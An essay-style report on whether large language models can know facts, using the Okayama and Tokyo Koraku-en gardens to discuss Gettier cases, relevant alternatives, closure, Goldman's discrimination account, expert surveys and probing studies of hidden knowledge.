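# Whether AI systems know things, and what the closure problem implies for their claims to be right

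## What it means to say that an AI system knows something

A knowledge ascription is a statement of the form "S knows that p", where S is a person or a system and p is a claim. Examples are "Susan knows that the shop is open" and "the model knows that the garden is in Okayama". According to Hannon's *Knowledge, Concept of*, "know" is among the ten most used English verbs, and people use it far more often than words like "justification" or "reliability" to judge one another's grasp of things. People now make knowledge ascriptions about AI systems too, chiefly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models also make them about themselves, as when a user asks "Are you sure?" and the model replies "Yes, I know that this is correct".

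Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long asked what S must have, besides a right answer, for "S knows that p" to be true. They mainly study knowledge of facts, as opposed to knowing a person or knowing how to ride a bicycle. Knowing where something is counts as knowledge of a fact because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, revised January 2026) explains for similar cases, a person knows the answer to such a question by knowing the claim that answers it. Any claim that S knows something also has someone who makes or judges it, such as a user, a tester, a philosopher, or perhaps another program. This report calls that party the evaluator (philosophers also say "attributor").

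### Why a right answer is necessary and not enough

Nobody can know something that is false. No one has ever known that 84 is a prime number, however sure they felt, because it isn't one. In ordinary speech, though, when a home team comes from far behind to win in the final seconds, people may still say that the spectators had "known" it would lose. The philosopher Allan Hazlett has argued from such usage that "knows" does not imply truth, but most epistemologists treat the remark as an exaggeration.

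"The model knows that p" is a statement about both the model and the world. An engineer who inspected every number inside a model still could not tell whether it knows where a certain garden is without also finding out where the garden is. Knowing how confident the model is would not be enough either.

Knowing something requires more than being right about it. Suppose William flips a coin, feels certain for no reason that it will land tails, and sees it land tails. He was right, but he did not know that it would. The natural solution is to require good grounds as well, so that S knows that p if p is true, S believes that p, and S has adequate justification for believing it. Textbooks call this the traditional analysis, although its critics did the most to formulate it.

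*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed that a belief can be supported by good evidence and still be true only by luck. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, because Jones has had one for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has no idea where another friend, Brown, is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. The inference is valid, since an "either/or" claim is true whenever one half of it is. In fact, Jones is driving a rented car and owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason to hold it, but he does not know it, because his evidence was for the false half and he picked the true half by chance.

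Nearly all epistemologists accept that verdict, and no analysis proposed since has won general agreement. They broadly agree that S doesn't know something if S is right about it through the wrong kind of accident, and much of the later work is about which kind that is.

"Knows" may also have a weaker sense that requires only true belief. The philosopher John Hawthorne gives the example of someone who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. One natural way to find out is to count the students who answer "Vienna", without asking how they arrived at it. Tests of language models commonly count right answers in the same way. Some philosophers consider this a real sense of the word and others consider it loose talk, but even those who accept it mostly agree that there is a stronger sense that excludes lucky guesses. The stronger sense matters to someone who has to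 act on an answer and can't check it against a known correct answer.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units in layers, with a number called a weight on each connection between them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how such a network comes to answer questions. Training begins with internet-scale text, often trillions of words. Given a stretch of that text, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. After "To be or not to", it might give "be" the highest probability. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error in the network's predictions, and repeats this over a vast number of examples. Further training, on sample conversations and on responses that people have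 ranked, turns the text-completer into a system that follows instructions. When a user types a question (the prompt), the model computes probabilities for the next token, appends a likely one, and runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete.

Many chatbots can search the web, but a model that works from its weights alone is connected to a garden in Japan through sentences people wrote about the garden and whatever effect those sentences had on its weights. It doesn't consult a map, and it produces true and false answers by the same procedure.

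Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to conclude that such a system only predicts tokens and therefore cannot know anything, because the goal that shaped a system in training does not completely describe what the system does. They also caution that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, for example because the test question was in its training text or because a superficial pattern happens to match the correct answer. Whether a model has any states that could amount to knowledge is a separate dispute. Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue in *LLMs don't know anything* that it does not. The questions below only require us to suppose that a model could know things.

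### The garden in Okayama

Suppose a user asks a language model where the Koraku-en garden is, and the model answers "Okayama". The answer is true. The feudal lord Ikeda Tsunamasa ordered a vassal to begin the garden there in 1687, and Okayama Prefecture has owned it since 1884, according to *Three Centuries of Beauty*, the history on the garden's official site.

Tokyo also has a Koraku-en, in Bunkyō ward. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, its construction began in 1629 under the first lord of the Mito clan, and it is three minutes' walk from Korakuen station. People now call the Okayama garden "Okayama Kōrakuen" to distinguish it from Tokyo's, as Ono and Edwards (2010) explain in *Okayama Kōrakuen garden*, an entry in their dictionary of Japanese gardens. The Tokyo garden is called "Koishikawa Kōrakuen" for the same reason, although Ono and Edwards (2010) list it simply as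 *Kōrakuen garden*. The example therefore assumes that the user means the garden the Ikeda lords built, and that the conversation makes this clear.

An alternative to a claim is a possible situation in which the claim is false. If the claim is that the garden is in Okayama, one alternative is that it is in Tokyo, and another is that it is in Kyoto. A third is that the air raid of 1945, which in fact damaged the garden badly, destroyed it for good. There are also more fanciful alternatives, such as a hoax involving everyone who ever wrote about the garden.

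Many philosophers hold that S can know that p without ruling out every alternative. The alternatives that S must rule out are called the relevant ones. If S had to rule out all of them, nobody would know much. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who recognises a phone by sight as an iPhone 16 Plus. To know this, the person presumably has to be able to tell that model from an iPhone 15 Pro, but may not have to be able to tell it from a replica built as a film prop. In the garden example, Tokyo looks like a relevant alternative, given the names, and the hoax does not. It is much harder to say what makes an alternative relevant than to give examples.

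To rule out an alternative, a system needs discriminative ability, the capacity to respond differently when p is true and when the alternative holds instead. The philosopher Alvin Goldman put this ability at the centre of his account of knowledge in 1976. A stopped clock lacks it, because it shows the same time whatever the time is. Bertrand Russell observed that someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right gets a true belief about the time, but not knowledge.

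A language model can resemble the stopped clock. Suppose model A has learned a bare association between "Koraku-en" and "Okayama". It would answer "Okayama" even to a user who asked about the Koraku-en that the lords of Mito began in 1629, while model B would correctly answer "Tokyo". Both models correctly answer "Okayama" when asked about the Ikeda garden, so a test with only that question would give them the same mark, though only B can tell Okayama from Tokyo. (Asking about the Mito garden is a practical substitute for testing the alternative directly, since nobody can move the Ikeda garden to Tokyo and retrain the models.) Discriminative ability is also relative to an alternative. Model A may answer questions about gardens in Kyoto correctly, and so be able to tell Okayama from Kyoto but not from Tokyo.

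### Two questions about the answer

Two people can give different answers about whether model A knows that the garden is in Okayama. A traveller who is about to buy a rail ticket has heard of a Koraku-en in both Okayama and Tokyo. The traveller wants the model to rule out Tokyo, finds that it cannot, and says that the model does not know. A teacher has set a quiz in which the choices are Okayama, Kyoto and Hiroshima, and does not think of Tokyo. The model picks Okayama, for the right sort of reason as far as those three cities go, and the teacher says that it knows.

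The model has the same weights and abilities in both cases. Perhaps the traveller and the teacher are both right, because what "knows" requires on each occasion depends partly on what the evaluator wants ruled out. Or perhaps one of them is mistaken, because the model's abilities and its actual circumstances, including the fact that Tokyo has a garden of nearly the same name, settle whether it knows, whatever anyone has in mind. The model's abilities matter on both views, but the views differ on what determines which alternatives the model must be able to rule out.

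The other question is about what the model may add to its answer. Suppose model B knows that the garden is in Okayama, and the user asks whether its answer is right. B replies that it is. This reply is a correctness claim, which is a system's statement that an answer it gave is correct, or that it knows the answer is correct. Anyone can read in the conversation that B answered "Okayama", and the garden is in Okayama, so B's answer was correct. It follows that B did not confuse two gardens or repeat an error from its training text. If B knows that the garden is in Okayama, does it also know that it has made no mistake?

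According to the closure principle, whoever knows p, and believes q because p entails it, knows q. This suggests that if B knows the Ikeda garden is in Okayama, it can also know that it has made no mistake in saying so. The principle is attractive because deduction seems to add to what one knows. Gettier's argument relied on a similar assumption, that someone who has justification for a belief also has justification for whatever he deduces from it. But some philosophers, including Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick, reject closure for knowledge, and the garden example suggests why. B can tell the Ikeda garden from the one in Tokyo. But if its training text had been wrong about the Ikeda garden in a way B could not detect, B would still have printed "Okayama" and the same assurance that the answer was correct. Its ability to tell the two gardens apart does not seem to help it rule out such an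 error, yet the claim that it has made no mistake entails that there was none.

### What this means for someone relying on a model

People who use a model often rely on someone else's claim about what it knows, such as a developer's statement that it knows geography. If the evaluator's purposes help to fix what "knows" requires, that statement can be true when the developer makes it and false when the traveller repeats it. It would then help the traveller to know which wrong answers the developer's test offered as alternatives to the right ones. If the evaluator's purposes make no difference, a true statement stays true when the traveller repeats it. The traveller still has to find out whether it was true, and a test that never mentioned Tokyo is poor evidence that it was.

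A model's claim that its answer is right matters most when the user cannot check the answer and asks the model instead. If closure fails here, a model might know where the garden is without knowing that its answer is right. If closure holds, a model that knows the answer can also know that the answer is right, but saying so helps the user only if the model does it after right answers and not after wrong ones.

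*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) separates a model's ability to pick out its individual errors from its calibration, the agreement between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time and states 75 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. The paper conjectures that the usual remedies for false answers fail because models are weak at picking out individual errors. In its example, a model must discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its errors from 25 per cent to 5 per cent.

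Users also cannot be relied on to tell which answers are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in the answers of three language models with the models' own confidence, and people's confidence generally matched the answers' accuracy less well. The mismatch shrank when the explanations varied with the model's confidence. The wording around an answer therefore affects how much people trust it, and a correctness claim is wording of that kind whether or not the model knows the claim is true.

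## Whether a language model has anything that could count as knowledge

Model B can tell the Koraku-en in Okayama from the one in Tokyo, and model A cannot. This bears on what the two models know only if a language model can know anything. A guidebook may list both gardens under the right cities, but nobody thinks it knows where they are. Some researchers think language models don't know things either. Others credit them with a limited or unusual kind of knowledge, and at least two philosophers think they know things much as people do.

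### Five definitions and a survey

Some of the disagreement is about what "know" means. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions from philosophy, worked out what each would require of a language model, and surveyed philosophers and computer scientists about them. Most of the definitions involve belief. The paper counts a model as believing p if it has high confidence in p compared with the other possible answers, for example in "Okayama" compared with "Tokyo" and "Kyoto". Respondents rated an informal version of each definition from 1 to 5. The table treats 4 and 5 as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

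| Definition | What a model needs in order to know p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p, everything that follows from p, and nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and there is a rationale for p or some other partial explanation of how the model reached it | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
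| Knowledge as basic | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful prediction | the model probably has true beliefs about p and about the relevant claims that follow from p | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Fierro and colleagues' translations are rough in places. They credit the justified-true-belief definition to Robert Nozick, who instead argued that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Their "knowledge bank" is a version of Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge is basic and that philosophers should explain belief in terms of it. The most extreme reading they consider is that a model knows whatever it outputs. Williamson holds that nobody can know a falsehood, so the respondents'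 dislike of this definition is weak evidence against his view.

The true-belief definition also requires a very demanding form of closure. A model that calls platypuses mammals but denies that mammals lay eggs does not meet the definition. If the definition is read strictly, no human meets it either, because nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe.

The survey also asked whether language models have knowledge now. Among the philosophers, 54 per cent said no and 11 per cent said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31 per cent said no and 34 per cent said yes. More respondents in both groups said that models can have knowledge in theory. On that question, 24 per cent of the philosophers said yes and 33 per cent said no, while 55 per cent of the computer scientists said yes and 21 per cent said no. The other respondents were mostly undecided, found the question too unclear,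 or thought that there was no fact of the matter. Only 22 per cent of the philosophers denied that non-human entities can know things, so many of those who said models lack knowledge were objecting to language models in particular.

These percentages come from only 105 respondents, of whom about 53 called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists, so the gap between "yes" and "no" among the computer scientists is about one person. The team recruited through mailing lists and contacts at other universities, and people who volunteer for a survey on this subject may not think like their colleagues. The answers are also about 2024 models. The survey is good evidence that experts disagree, but a poor estimate of how many hold each view.

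### Knowledge as an ability

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, say that a language model has "instrumental knowledge" when it responds successfully to a suitably wide range of prompts, with answers that are often approximately true and relevant. They contrast this with the "worldly knowledge" that people ordinarily have. For example, someone who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball uses a mental model of how objects move, and the structure of that model matches the world's.

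They argue that a text-predictor could acquire instrumental knowledge because predicting text well requires working out what task the text poses. A paragraph that begins "In summary" needs a different continuation from a half-finished translation. A model that infers the task and adjusts its predictions to fit has learned more than the rules of a language, though it may have learned little about the physical world.

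Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It answered correctly all ten times. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly in eight out of ten attempts, saying that the cube is easier to balance on the sphere. They suggest that the model may have been comparing the plausibility of the phrases themselves, which works for common wordings and fails for rare ones.

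Instrumental knowledge requires less than philosophers usually require of knowledge. A model's answers need only be often roughly true, whereas ordinary knowledge requires the particular claim to be true. The definition doesn't mention belief. Its standard of reliability is also loose, which matters because, as the cube example shows, a model can be right every time about a fact in one wording and mostly wrong about it in another. The standard also applies to a whole range of prompts, so a model could have instrumental knowledge of geography and still not know that the Ikeda garden is in Okayama, because it gets that answer right by luck.

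Yildirim and Paul accept that instrumental knowledge must be about the world to some degree to count as knowledge in the ordinary sense. The best evidence they found that prediction can produce such knowledge is a study in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model on sequences of legal Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could still read the state of the whole board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that internal board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. But Othello has only 64 squares, and the training set had more than a million examples. The evidence was weaker for models trained on ordinary text. In one study, the similarities between colours in a model's representations correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive.

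In a letter replying to a later version of this argument, Goddu and colleagues object that psychologists use "instrumental knowledge" to mean an animal's or a person's grasp of what difference their own actions make. Someone who watches lights on a wall cycle through green, yellow and red can predict the next colour without any idea that there is a traffic light outside. They argue that no amount of prediction amounts to understanding what produces the sequence. The Othello result counts against this as a general claim, since that model did acquire a representation of what produced its sequences.

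Goddu and colleagues' other objection doesn't depend on what is inside the model. They argue that maps and abacuses don't know anything because they are tools, and that the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use them. They say language models likewise perform our tasks and none of their own. But performing someone else's task can't be enough to rule out knowledge, since a hired interpreter does that and knows both languages. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the interpreter also has a life and purposes of her own. The dispute would then be about whether only something with its own purposes can know anything, and experiments on models are unlikely to settle that.

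### A shared mechanism behind many answers

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) sets a standard for knowledge that requires more than successful behaviour but doesn't require a mind with purposes. She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of "tacit knowledge", which lies between explicit knowledge and merely conforming to a rule. An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge because it contains the statement "Paris is the capital of France" and looks it up. A program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly conforms to the rule "pointy ears mean cat", but it may conform equally well to "slit pupils mean cat", and its behaviour on those pictures doesn't reveal which feature it uses. When a system has tacit knowledge of a rule, nobody can simply read the rule off the system, but something in it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour.

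Davies set three conditions:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences do.
- **Causal systematicity.** Inputs that concern the same fact must lead to their outputs through a common mechanism. The same component has to be at work whether the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" or "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to".
- **Syntactic structure.** The internal representations of those inputs must share a property that sets the common mechanism going.

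Davies thought that neural networks typically lack syntactic structure, because they represent a word differently in different contexts. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar patterns can serve the same purpose as identical ones. Current language models convert each word into a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. If this similarity is enough to send related prompts through the same mechanism, then the patterns don't need to be identical for Davies's purposes.

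Her evidence for a common mechanism is an experiment that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They located the parts of a model that seemed to matter most for recalling a fact and rewrote the association stored there. After they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it would also mention passing the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would have changed its answer to only one prompt. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and usually left unrelated facts unchanged.

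Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread, and others affected unrelated answers. Another team, working with the early model GPT-J, found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits where the fact was supposedly stored, so the method may not reliably find the mechanism. Budding also leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word, since someone can have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule without having the concepts to state it or any belief about it.

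After the edit, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin because of the same sort of internal state that previously made it answer "Paris". The Berlin claim is false, so the model can't know it, and having this sort of state is therefore not sufficient for knowledge. Model A's bare association between "Koraku-en" and "Okayama" might also pass Meng and colleagues' test. The experiment is still evidence that models have states that guide their answers across many wordings and that can be true or false.

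### The case for full cognition

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans, with beliefs, knowledge, desires and plans. They think nobody needs to look inside the model to establish this. The thesis is neutral about consciousness. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats the book as unusually broad, because most participants in the debate defend or deny particular mental capacities.

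Cappelen and Dever start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question "What is the capital of France?" and answers it correctly. They then add general principles that connect one mental capacity with another. If people can rely on something to answer many different questions about a subject correctly, it has some knowledge of that subject. Anything that knows things believes them. Anything that answers questions acts, and anything that acts has intentions and goals. Someone who accepts the observations and the principles therefore has to accept that ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

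Critics will say that "understands" and "answers" already assume what is in dispute. Cappelen and Dever reply that we credit other people with minds from the same sort of observation, without examining their neurons. They also reject the complaint that the model is "just" autocomplete, since being a basketball player doesn't make Michael Jordan just a basketball player. And they don't think mistakes show that a model has no mind, since children make things up and have minds. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with them that traditional philosophical views build in assumptions about humans.

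The comparison with other people is weaker than Cappelen and Dever suggest. Developers train chatbots on human text and on human ratings of their responses, so a chatbot would probably sound thoughtful whether or not it had thoughts. This undermines the inference from thoughtful-sounding text to a mind more than it undermines the inference from correct answers to knowledge, because imitating an expert's style isn't enough to answer a wide range of unfamiliar questions correctly. The principle that Cappelen and Dever need for the second inference is one of their more plausible ones, but it applies only to systems that answer reliably.

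Cappelen and Dever also discuss the objection that a model has no senses, so it has no evidence, and therefore no justification and no knowledge. One reply is that ChatGPT can give good reasons for many of its claims, such as the claim that the Velvet Underground influenced punk. But it is unclear what evidence it has for a bare fact, such as that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. Cappelen and Dever doubt that the model was simply told this in its training text, because a network that doesn't yet understand English can't learn something by being told it in English. They tentatively suggest that the model's evidence is its own inclination to complete "The capital of Mongolia is" with "Ulaanbaatar". They compare this to a native speaker's sense that a sentence is grammatical, which is evidence that it is grammatical even if the speaker can't explain why.

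I don't think the comparison carries over to geography.

Speakers' judgements largely determine what counts as grammatical English, but the capital of Mongolia doesn't depend on what anyone is inclined to say. Cappelen and Dever also suggest that a model believes a claim because it is inclined to make that claim. If the same inclination is both the belief and the evidence for it, then the model has evidence for all its beliefs, including the false ones. An inclination to say "Okayama" is useful evidence only if inclinations of that kind usually produce true answers.

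### The case against belief

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that models form beliefs. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of tokens, guided by the probabilities that the model computes. This procedure does not distinguish true continuations from false ones. It produces a true answer when the probabilities happen to match the facts, and a "hallucination", a fluent falsehood, when they don't. On this view, larger models estimate the probabilities better but get no closer to having beliefs, and connecting a model to documents or search tools makes it more convincing without making it know more.

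The random-walk description of the procedure is accurate, but it leaves out how the network arrives at the probabilities. If one internal state raises the probability of "Paris" after dozens of differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower, then the walk depends on something that works at least a little like a belief. People also use a shared process for true and false answers, recalling a false memory in much the same way as a true one. We need experiments to find out whether anything inside a model differs between its right and wrong answers, because the random-walk description can't settle that question.

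Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more convincing when they compare how people and models correct themselves. Human judgement is slow and biased, but the world, other people and institutions keep exposing its errors. A model that works from its weights alone has access to the world only through text. It can still respond to new information in a conversation. Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and it was 99.9 per cent confident that a marble drawn at random was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to zero. That looks like changing one's mind for a good reason, although the conversation did not change the model's weights.

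### Whether a user can learn from a source that knows nothing

Suppose the critics are right and model B knows nothing. The traveller asks it where the Ikeda garden is, reads "Okayama", believes the answer and buys the right ticket. It isn't obvious whether the traveller now knows where the garden is.

Closure extends knowledge from a claim to what follows from it. Counter-closure principles go from a piece of knowledge back to its source. The principle for inference says that if someone knows q only by inferring it from p, then they know p. The principle for testimony says that if a hearer knows p only because a speaker said so, then the speaker knows p. These principles are appealing because it seems that nobody can pass on knowledge they don't have. Baggio's *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* examines the claim that they prevent AI systems from giving users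 knowledge the systems lack. If the testimony principle applies to chatbots, and chatbots know nothing, then the traveller doesn't know where the garden is, and nobody else who relied on a chatbot alone knows what it told them.

Philosophers have offered counterexamples to both principles. Ted Warfield imagines a lecturer who carefully counts 53 people in a room that holds 52 and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. The lecturer seems to know that there are enough handouts, despite inferring it from a falsehood. Jennifer Lackey imagines a teacher who rejects the theory of evolution for religious reasons but teaches it accurately from good sources. The teacher doesn't believe the theory and so doesn't know that it is true, yet the pupils seem to learn it from her.

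A defender of counter-closure can say that the pupils really learn from the biologists whose work the teacher passes on. The same could be true of the garden, since the model was trained on text written by people who knew where it was. This defence helps less when the model produces an answer that nobody had written down before.

Another, simpler solution is to treat the model as an instrument. A thermometer doesn't know the temperature, but people learn it from the thermometer, and no principle about testimony prevents this. Goddu and colleagues could accept this, since they think that knowledge belongs to the users of tools. But a thermometer is informative because its reading would have been different if the temperature had been. One that always showed 20 degrees would be as useless as the stopped clock. So the traveller could still learn from a model that knows nothing, provided that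 its answers depend on the facts in a similar way.

The arguments about alternatives and closure require only that a model have states that guide its answers and can be right or wrong, which is a much weaker claim than the Whole Hog Thesis. The editing experiments are reasonable evidence that some models have such states. Someone who refuses to call any of these states knowledge can still ask what else such a state would have to do to count as knowledge if it belonged to something that could know.

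## Knowledge as the ability to tell the truth from its alternatives

Suppose a language model has internal states that guide its answers and can be right or wrong. On the account in Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), such a state would count as knowledge only if it also rested on an ability to tell the truth from its alternatives. Goldman was writing about what people see, so this section presents his cases before turning to language models.

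### Barns and twins

In Goldman's example, Henry is driving through the countryside and naming things for his son. He sees a barn in full view, has good eyesight and takes his time, and says "That's a barn". Most people would say he knows it is one. Goldman then adds that the district is full of papier-mâché copies that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has just arrived and happens to be looking at a real barn, but he would have taken a copy for a barn too. Goldman expected his readers to withdraw the claim that Henry knows.

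The traditional analysis can't explain the change, because Henry's belief is true and his evidence is the same in both versions. Goldman's earlier theory, on which the fact must cause the belief, can't explain it either, since a real barn causes the belief both times. Other philosophers had proposed that S doesn't know p if learning some truth would destroy S's justification. Learning about the copies would destroy Henry's. But Goldman objected that one can almost always find such a truth, so hardly anyone would know anything.

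Goldman argues that a person knows p only if they can distinguish the actual situation from every relevant situation in which p is false. It was always possible that Henry was looking at a copy, but the copies in the district make that possibility relevant or, as Goldman added, make us consider it relevant. He left open which is right, and the next section discusses that question.

His other main example is about twins. Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly takes her for Judy. She has an identical twin, Trudy. If Sam regularly gets the twins right, he has some way of telling them apart, even if he can't say what it is, and he knows that this is Judy. If he would have taken Trudy for Judy, he is right only by accident. This suggested a first analysis, on which S knows p by perception if and only if:

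- S believes p through perception, without inferring it;
- p is true; and
- there is no relevant claim q, incompatible with p, such that S would still believe p if q were true.

### The dachshund and the wolf

Goldman then gave a counterexample to this analysis. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes that it is a dog. Wolves often visit the field, and Oscar would mistake a wolf for a dog because he confuses wolves with German shepherds. So there is a relevant situation in which "that is a dog" is false and Oscar would still believe it. The analysis therefore implies that Oscar doesn't know that the dachshund is a dog, which is absurd.

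The analysis goes wrong because it depends only on what Oscar would believe, not on how he would come to believe it. Goldman's repair was to count only "perceptual equivalents" of the actual situation. These are possible situations in which the person would form the same belief from an experience that matches the actual one in every respect that helps cause the belief. The dachshund's long body and droopy ears help cause Oscar's belief, and a wolf has neither, so seeing a wolf is not a perceptual equivalent of seeing the dachshund.

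The two experiences need not be identical. Trudy's eyebrows may have a different shape from Judy's, and Sam may see the difference. If he doesn't use eyebrow shape to recognise Judy, Trudy is still a perceptual equivalent for him, though not for the twins' mother, who can tell them apart.

The viewing conditions can also differ. A device that bent the light from a wolf to make it look like a dachshund would produce a perceptual equivalent, but such devices are too unusual to be relevant unless one is actually present. Suppose someone sees a candle through hidden mirrors that make it appear straight ahead, where it in fact is. Goldman denied that this person knows where the candle is, because the mirrors make it a relevant possibility that the candle is behind the viewer.

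Goldman added a final condition because of another case about Sam. A blow to the head leaves Sam disposed to recognise Judy only by a mole over her left eye, and on the same day she happens to develop one. Sam can now tell the twins apart, but Goldman doubted that Sam knows which one he is seeing. He therefore required the tendency to form the belief to have "an appropriate genesis", and admitted that he couldn't say what makes one appropriate. In a language model, the tendency comes from training. An association that training drew from many accounts of the garden seems more likely to meet this condition than one produced by a corrupted file that happened to name the right city.

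Goldman described a perceiver as a mechanism with two parts. One part turns sensory stimulation into internal states called percepts, and the other turns percepts into beliefs. Either part can be too coarse. Sam's eyesight may be too poor to register the eyebrows, or he may register them and ignore them.

### Doors and animals

In his closing pages, Goldman considered an electric-eye door, which people are tempted to say "knows" someone is coming. He treated this as a metaphor, but he thought a correct definition of knowledge should explain why it is so natural. His definition does, because the door has a way of telling whether something is in front of it. Saying that the door has good reasons or adequate evidence would be much odder. He concluded that philosophers had overintellectualised knowledge, and he traced the concept to abilities people share with other animals, such as telling predators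 from prey.

Goldman's account helps with the objection that a model has no evidence for a bare fact such as the capital of Mongolia, because it doesn't require a knower to have evidence it could cite. But it does require a belief. It therefore gives no reason to think that a door literally knows anything, and someone who denies that models have beliefs can deny on that ground that they have knowledge.

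### Changing the world and changing the question

Goldman limited his analysis to perception, and even there he set aside relations such as where a thing is. Applying it to a model's answer about a garden therefore goes beyond what he covered. The obvious extension replaces the thing seen with the question, the percept with the network's internal state, and the belief with the answer.

In some of Goldman's alternatives, the same object has different properties, as when a blue ball might have been green. In others, a different object is in its place, as when Trudy might have been standing where Judy was. The garden example includes both kinds, and a model can handle one well and the other badly.

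Suppose first that Ikeda Tsunamasa had built his garden in Kyoto. People would then have written about a garden in Kyoto, and a model trained on that text would presumably answer "Kyoto". This is true of model A as well as model B, because even model A's bare association came from text that depended on where the garden was.

If we leave the world as it is and ask about the Mito garden instead, Model A still answers "Okayama". So it fails when we change the question, even though it passes when we change the world.

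The reverse can also happen. A model might have learned about both gardens from a list whose compiler had visited the Tokyo garden but only guessed where the other one was, from the name of the Ikeda family's domain. The model would answer both questions correctly. But if the Ikeda garden had been in Kyoto, the compiler would still have guessed Okayama, and the model would still have answered "Okayama".

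In practice, testers will mostly change the question. A model that correctly answers questions that are easy to confuse has shown that it can tell the names and descriptions apart, which is weaker evidence that its answers depend on the facts.

A wrong answer about the Mito garden doesn't always count against a right answer about the Ikeda garden either. Suppose model C has learned a lot about the Ikeda lords and their garden but nothing about the Mito lords. Asked about the Mito garden, it relies on the name "Koraku-en" and answers "Okayama". Like Oscar's mistake about the wolf, this mistake has a different cause from the correct answer. Models A and C give the same answers to both questions, but a tester could tell them apart by asking where the Ikeda lords built their famous garden, without naming it. Model C could still answer, but model A would have lost its only clue.

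### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

Goldman's two parts roughly correspond to two steps in a language model, which turns a question into internal states and then turns those states into an answer. If the Ikeda and Mito questions produce the same internal state, no later step can distinguish the two questions. If the states differ but the difference doesn't affect the answer, the model is like Sam when he sees the eyebrows and ignores them.

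Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found many cases that look like the latter. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as its ability to rank correct answers above plausible incorrect ones. For each question they form every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, give each answer a score, and calculate:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

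A model with K = 1 has full knowledge of the fact by this definition. The scores can come from the model's observable probabilities, such as its probability of producing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states and estimates whether an answer is correct. The team trained the probe on other questions so the probe could not learn the facts under test. A model has "hidden knowledge" if K is higher with internal scores than with any observable ones.

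One of their questions is close to the garden example. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. When asked who produces the Volvo B58, Google's small model Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked three of them correctly, its "True" judgements ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. The shared name seems to have distorted the output even though the internal states contained enough information to separate the bus from the engine.

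The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three small open models. The probe did better than every observable score for every model and type of question, by 40 per cent on average (57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama). In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The probe's practical use is limited because it can't select a correct answer that is missing from the samples. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, but accuracy would have reached 32 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

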